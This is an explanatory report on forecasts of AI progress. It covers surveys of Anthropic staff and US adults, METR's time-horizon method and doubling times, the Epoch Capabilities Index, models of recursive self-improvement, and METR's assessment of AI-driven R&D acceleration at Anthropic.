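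In one set of questions, both groups said when they expected AI to be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it for them. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

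The true gap is probably a little wider. Adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers, so the 39% is a share of adults with an opinion, or 31% to 34% of everyone asked. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question.

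The researchers also asked how much of people's own work AI could do by 2030. Employed US adults said 28% on average and Anthropic's staff said 75%. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups do different jobs, so these figures measure disagreement about AI less cleanly than the Nobel question does. A nurse who says 20% and a programmer who says 80% may agree about what AI will be able to do.

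People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was much the same among Anthropic's staff and the public. Sacher and colleagues infer that the two groups share a theory of the labour market and differ mainly over how capable AI will become. This is plausible, but someone who is generally alarmed about AI might give high answers to both questions without reasoning from one to the other. Agreement between the groups also doesn't show that the theory is right, since Anthropic's employees are not experts on labour markets. Neither question is about obsolescence in the market sense.

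The researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth those answers implied. The median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. Neither group had forecast these numbers, so they depend on the model as well as the answers. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

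### How much do insiders know?

Anthropic's staff see AI at work on a scale that few other people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose as employees adopted new tools, and the researchers also found this rise when they followed the same employee over time. Insiders may also know about models before the public can use them. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model before the panel's ninth wave, and some panelists cited this as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable.

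But people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies and to stay in them. Their employer's success also depends on AI improving. Staff may answer sincerely, but they work with colleagues who expect much the same thing. A poll of one company can't separate what employees learned at work from what they believed when they joined. Anthropic also says the answers are not its plans or its official forecast.

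Their experience also comes from an unusual company that has rebuilt its work around AI. Even there, Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents. The company still needs people to decide what the agents should do and whether they have done it properly.

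The staff's answers are therefore most useful as evidence about what AI will be able to do in software and similar work over the next few years, and are much weaker evidence about jobs that Anthropic's employees don't do. The staff and the LEAP experts may also disagree less than it seems, because a system could make one Nobel-level discovery in 2030 and still be unable to do most of an accountant's job.

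### Which forecasts can be compared?

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2047 for HLMI and LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, but the closeness of these dates is mostly a coincidence. HLMI ought to come later than AGI, because it requires physical work and a lower cost than human labour, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires neither. The two groups also differ in profession, and LEAP's question assumes that the panel will recognise AGI this century.

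Metaculus defines AGI differently. Its best-known AGI question has required a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to tell it from a human, assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and do well on broad exam questions and programming problems. The model car task tests physical skill, which LEAP's definition leaves out, but none of the criteria cover cost or the ability to do a whole job. A Metaculus date for AGI therefore can't be used to confirm or contradict LEAP's.

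The table lists the main forecasts. Readers can compare answers only within a row, and only if the last column gives no reason for caution.

| Question | When asked | Answers | Comparison within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year most LEAP panelists agree AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (medians) | Yes |
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks of eight hours or more | April–May 2026 | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 (medians) | Yes |
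| Share of LEAP panelists who will choose each scenario in 2030 | 2025 | Experts: rapid 23%, slow 28% (averages) | Yes, but as shares of the panel and not as probabilities |
| Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | August 2026 | US adults 39% yes, Anthropic staff 91% yes | Roughly, since only adults could answer "don't know" |
| Share of own work AI could do by 2030 | August 2026 | US workers 28%, Anthropic staff 75% (averages) | No, because the jobs differ |
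| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | October 2023 | AI researchers 2047 (group forecast) | One group only |

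## What do measured trends imply if they continue?

Forecasters can also start from measurements instead of opinions, by plotting AI models' test results against the models' release dates and extending the line. Most forecasts of this kind use METR's time horizon, which is also the basis for the LEAP question about eight-hour software tasks, or an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Forecasters still have to judge whether the trend will last and how closely the measured tasks resemble ordinary jobs.

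### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files contains a list of commands, took people a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, took 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

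METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours rather than two and a half. For 21 of the original tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

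Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here, t is the time a task takes people, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

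OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.81 with natural logarithms, which implies that GPT-5 has a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

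Those percentages are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A model's 50% horizon therefore depends partly on which tasks it can do, and only partly on how often it slips up.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because volume alone doesn't make a task long. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

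### The doubling time has roughly halved

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The slope implied that horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). But o3 was well above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

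By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but used a larger set of 228 tasks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the resulting horizons as 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes, or about twelve hours, for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The new set was soon running short of difficult tasks too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

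METR's next update was presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

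"About a working week" is a rough figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

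The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Kwa and colleagues had expected this, since most errors affect all the models alike. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, for example, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the doubling time hardly changes.

### From a working week to a working year

If the best models had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, on 20 November 2026, that horizon would have to grow 50-fold to reach a working year of 50 weeks, or 2,000 hours. That is about 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 40 months at seven.

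The dates depend considerably on how reliable a model must be. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, though both grew at almost the same rate. If the gap is still fivefold, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of eight hours and needs 8.0 doublings to reach 2,000 hours.

| Horizon reached | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at seven months each |
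|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours), 50% success | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| A working year (2,000 hours), 80% success | 8.0 | April 2029 | July 2031 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected the horizon to reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon grew from its November 2026 level at only the old pace, it would still reach that length before mid-2028.

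The same arithmetic makes the LEAP experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks look late, since a fivefold gap would put the best models at about that level already. This is only an estimate, because the gap between the two horizons may have changed. Extending the Mythos preview's 80% horizon from May gives a similar result, about six hours by 20 November at the slower pace and nearly eleven at the faster one.

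Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for much paid work. A firm would not keep a bookkeeper who got one tax return in five wrong. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects a 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but nobody knows how far behind it would be.

The dates depend more on the pace than on the starting point. If the 40-hour figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates move by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. The difference between the two paces moves the date for a working year by 19 months at 50% success and by 27 months at 80%.

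These trends cannot sensibly continue to the end of 2036. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would be more than 3,000 working years, and at 3.6 months it would be about 280 million. There are no human tasks of that length to compare with, so the trend must either slow down or become meaningless well before then. It is informative about the next few years, but forecasters looking further ahead need some account of what drives progress, because the pace may change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

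### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses a different problem, that no single benchmark stays useful for long. A benchmark can't separate models that all score zero or all score close to full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks on one scale. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

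The index uses nearly the same formula as METR:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to the results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. It doesn't need to time people doing the tasks, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

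The drawback is that the numbers have no meaning outside the index. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads Astra 167 to 164. These scores don't show how much more of a person's work Astra could take over than GPT-5 could.

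Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated on three of the four metrics it checked. Lewis dates the acceleration to about 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers, because a computer can check them. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This is weak evidence against a general speed-up, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

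Lewis suspects that the tests caused part of the acceleration. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are single actions that take people less than 30 seconds, and most of the others are longer projects. Models' scores start rising faster at about the point where the short tasks run out.

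Long tasks may show larger differences between models than short tasks do, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of finishing 34 steps without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69, about twice as many.

Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, and based on METR's own figures, the seam between the short tasks and the longer ones seems to explain only part of the change. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than the long-run rate. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 makes growth more than 90% faster.

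### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and most come with a program that checks the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length but improved at a similar rate on both. If that still holds, messiness delays the dates in the table without changing the trend.

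Prior knowledge also greatly affects how long a task takes. In a test involving repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a time horizon as the work a new employee or freelancer could do in that time. A task that takes such a person 40 hours might take an experienced colleague two to eight hours.

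AI companies' records of their own work pose a more serious challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's 80% horizon, 26.7 hours for 1 September, with OpenAI's and Google's estimates for real internal tasks. OpenAI's horizon was about twelve minutes and Google's about nine, so the extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

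Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. The 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR, and it is more than three times the eight hours found by dividing a 40-hour working week by the fivefold gap. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, which would lower the success rate at every length. But even eight hours is 40 times as long as twelve minutes. If that ratio held, AI would reach any given horizon on real work 19 months later than on METR's tasks at the faster pace, or 37 months later at the slower one.

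Naam argues that the ratio is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If the ratio is growing, messy work does more than delay the trend, and the dates in the table are a poor guide to when AI could do a researcher's job. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but they are direct evidence about real work, and they conflict with what Kwa and colleagues found on tasks built for testing. Forecasters who rely on the time horizon need to explain the difference.

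### What happens beyond the longest tasks?

Time Horizon 1.1 had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so a horizon of 2,000 hours is far outside the range that METR has checked. The November update added longer tasks, but few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test, and the length of such tasks is hard to establish. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that the data so far can't rule out. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

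METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. When they predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, their versions scored better than the standard method on all twelve measures of accuracy.

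The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows them as equal jumps. Models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and o3, which had one of 110 minutes, so some of the progress in those years looks larger than it was.

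Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the best models passed the flat stretch long ago. Their result matters more for extrapolation, because the relationship between human time and difficulty bends in the middle of the range METR has measured, so there is no reason to assume it runs straight from 30 hours to 2,000. Another flat stretch would make the dates in the table earlier, and a steep one would make them later. METR's standard method can't detect such bends, even with longer tasks, because it assumes a straight line.

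### Does capability come in equal units?

Lewis's more basic objection is that AI capability, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, has no scale on which each step is the same amount. A statement such as "AI is improving exponentially" assumes that such a scale exists. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. If minutes were units of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

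Lewis thinks the exponential growth in time horizons probably comes from how long people take on tasks. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child learning multiplication may take a thousand times as long over a problem as a doctoral student in mathematics, but few people would call the student a thousand times more capable. If human times behave this way, steady improvement in AI produces exponentially growing horizons. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon then show much the same progress on different scales, and Lewis notes that the index correlates well with the logarithm of the horizon. The straight line on Epoch AI's chart therefore gives people alarmed by METR's chart no reason to worry less, and METR's chart alone doesn't prove that progress is explosive.

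This is a good reason not to say that AI has become "ten times as capable". It is a weaker objection to the extrapolation, which predicts only when models will complete tasks of a certain length. A firm that pays people by the hour can use that prediction without knowing how much more capable the models have become. If anything, Lewis's account makes further doublings of the horizon less surprising, since they would need only steady progress. But if his account is right, the horizon depends heavily on which people METR timed.

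### From software to other cognitive work

Software work is unusual because a computer can often check it immediately. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons measured with METR's method also depend on the choice of human baseline and the family of tasks, according to *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems.

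Some fields may have no useful horizon. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a weak link between the two in understanding videos, and that another group found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. AI models still fail at some simple problems about space and physical motion that people solve in moments, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), yet they can do other work in minutes that would take a person an extremely long time.

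The latest tests also suggest that judgement lags behind. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed in the November update were useful. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index also fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

The software trend is therefore good evidence that AI will soon be able to do much longer programming projects when a computer can check the result. That would make programmers obsolete only in the capability sense and only for those tasks, because a horizon doesn't measure the cost of running the model or cover the rest of a programmer's job. To get a date for other office work, we also need to know the current horizon on that work and how fast it is growing. If the horizon for bookkeeping were a hundred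 times shorter than for software but grew just as fast, bookkeeping would be about two years behind at the faster pace and about four at the slower one. If the bookkeeping horizon grew more slowly, the delay would lengthen every year.

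## Could AI that does AI research bring the dates forward?

Extending a trend assumes that its causes stay the same, but one cause of AI progress is changing. Researchers at AI companies improve models by thinking of changes and testing them in experiments. AI agents now do part of this work, so a better model can shorten the wait for the next one, which can shorten the wait after that. If each round speeds up the next one enough, forecasts that extend a straight line will give dates that are too late. The speed-up will fade if each round helps less than the one before.

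In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show that it might not, because even fully automated research can slow down if improvements become harder to find or if it runs short of something that AI can't supply.

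### The condition for acceleration

The model centers on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 since 2019. Researchers and AI systems both raise efficiency, and higher efficiency makes the next AI systems more capable.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on a single number:

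E = a + b × c

Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. This directly changes the monthly efficiency gain by a% and raises the models' capability by c%. Each 1% of extra capability raises the monthly gain by b%, so b × c is the strength of the loop that runs through AI.

Progress keeps accelerating only if E is above 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and E is 0.8, the next two doublings take 13.8 and 15.8 months, and progress gradually slows. If E is 1.2, they take 10.4 and 9.1 months. With E fixed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real machine could do that, so E would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect these numbers to change over time, and a burst of acceleration could end well short of an explosion.

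In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that a is well below 1, because people find the easier improvements first. Estimates for software suggest the same, so the loop through AI has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, productivity would rise to 2.4 times its starting level at 9% per point, and to four times at 15%. By this estimate, the loop was still too weak in September 2026, but it was getting stronger.

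The speed of progress alone can't show whether the condition holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and that a system can pass the threshold before anyone sees it accelerate. Companies that learn from one another's improvements can also pass the threshold together, even if none would alone.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

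The most detailed outside evidence is a study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for the eleven weeks to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

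METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

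When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 probably understates it.

A one-off jump in AI progress brings later milestones forward by a fixed amount, while a faster rate brings them forward by more the further away they are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the chart and found that a mixture, a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the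 earlier rate, also matched the data quite well.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. This figure matters most for the feedback loop, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information on what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. People who saw the redacted evidence disagreed or were unsure about how to interpret parts of it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

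AI progress sped up by about 90% on Epoch AI's public index when reasoning models arrived in 2024, without much help from AI systems doing research. METR's comparison period starts just before that, so the new acceleration is in addition to the one in 2024. But the 2024 acceleration shows that people can speed up progress this much by finding one good idea, and such a speed-up need not lead to another.

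Anthropic's account was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic described the speed-up in its public risk report as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

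### Faster staff and faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. The uplift in staff members' work is much larger than the resulting speedup in AI progress, and people who confuse the two can be wrong by a factor of five.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This probably overstates the gain in their usefulness, because people may use AI to write low-value code that they would previously have skipped. One of METR's *Notes*, by Thomas Kwa, argues from standard economic assumptions that the eightfold increase implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speedup of 3x from AI tools, but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work.

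Even those answers may be too high, as METR had tentative reasons to doubt them. It has also been sceptical of similar surveys at Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the risk of automated research because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from overall progress to how much AI helps staff. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. This range assumes that software previously supplied between half and two thirds of overall progress.

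Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. She takes a software speed-up of 2x to 3x, to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures, and squares it to get a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. Researchers have also used up easy ideas sooner after several months at the faster pace, so she puts the uplift needed today at perhaps 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x from internal models. The two figures are close, but such self-reports have a poor record and her estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

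Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more than having ten times as many colleagues, who would get in one another's way. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. But in her calculation the uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its old pace, which is a reason for doubt.

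AI companies publish other figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June, agents had still put in less effort than people. Neither company's figure shows how much AI's work contributes to the next model.

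### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project uses figures like these to forecast its milestones, the nearest of which is the Automated Coder. Its original model estimated when METR's time horizon would reach the level an Automated Coder needs, but nobody knows what that level is. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of that level from three years of human work to one year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change and newer METR data moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

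By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains the method using a simple model with three inputs. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help.

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

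Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x now, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. That is just over 21 months from mid-August 2026, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
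|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of ten months | 4.25 | March 2030 |
| Uplift now of 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now of 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift needed of 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters more than the other two inputs because doubling it doubles the whole wait, while the others affect the date only through a logarithm. It is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would be one doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues adjust this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos preview was above the company's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo raises it to five months out of respect for colleagues who expect slower growth.

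Estimates of current uplift also vary widely. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April survey gave an average of 4x. Employees may overestimate their uplift, but this would distort the doubling time only if the bias changed over time.

The full model simulates how the pace of progress changes as AI takes over coding and then the choice of experiments. In August, the three forecasters combined it with their own judgement to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and his 90th percentile was April 2030. Brendan Halstead's were January 2029 and January 2050, and Eli Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. Their 90th percentiles spanned forty years, even though they shared a model. In February, Kwa had built a simpler model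 with eight inputs, which put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032.

### The move to 2027

METR's assessment changed the group's forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. A SAR would make human researchers unnecessary for improving AI software. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate remote work in general, would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

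They calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one, since AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

Cotra's arithmetic helps show why it was such a surprise. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding uplift was 2x. If AI had doubled all research labour and not just coding, software progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. To reach 1.7x, AI would have to multiply research labour by about four to six, even before easy ideas run out. Either AI was already helping researchers much more than the model assumed, or improvements were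 easier to find than assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues tested several explanations for their model's error and reached no strong conclusion.

Their new dates come from several methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
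| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain acceleration | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

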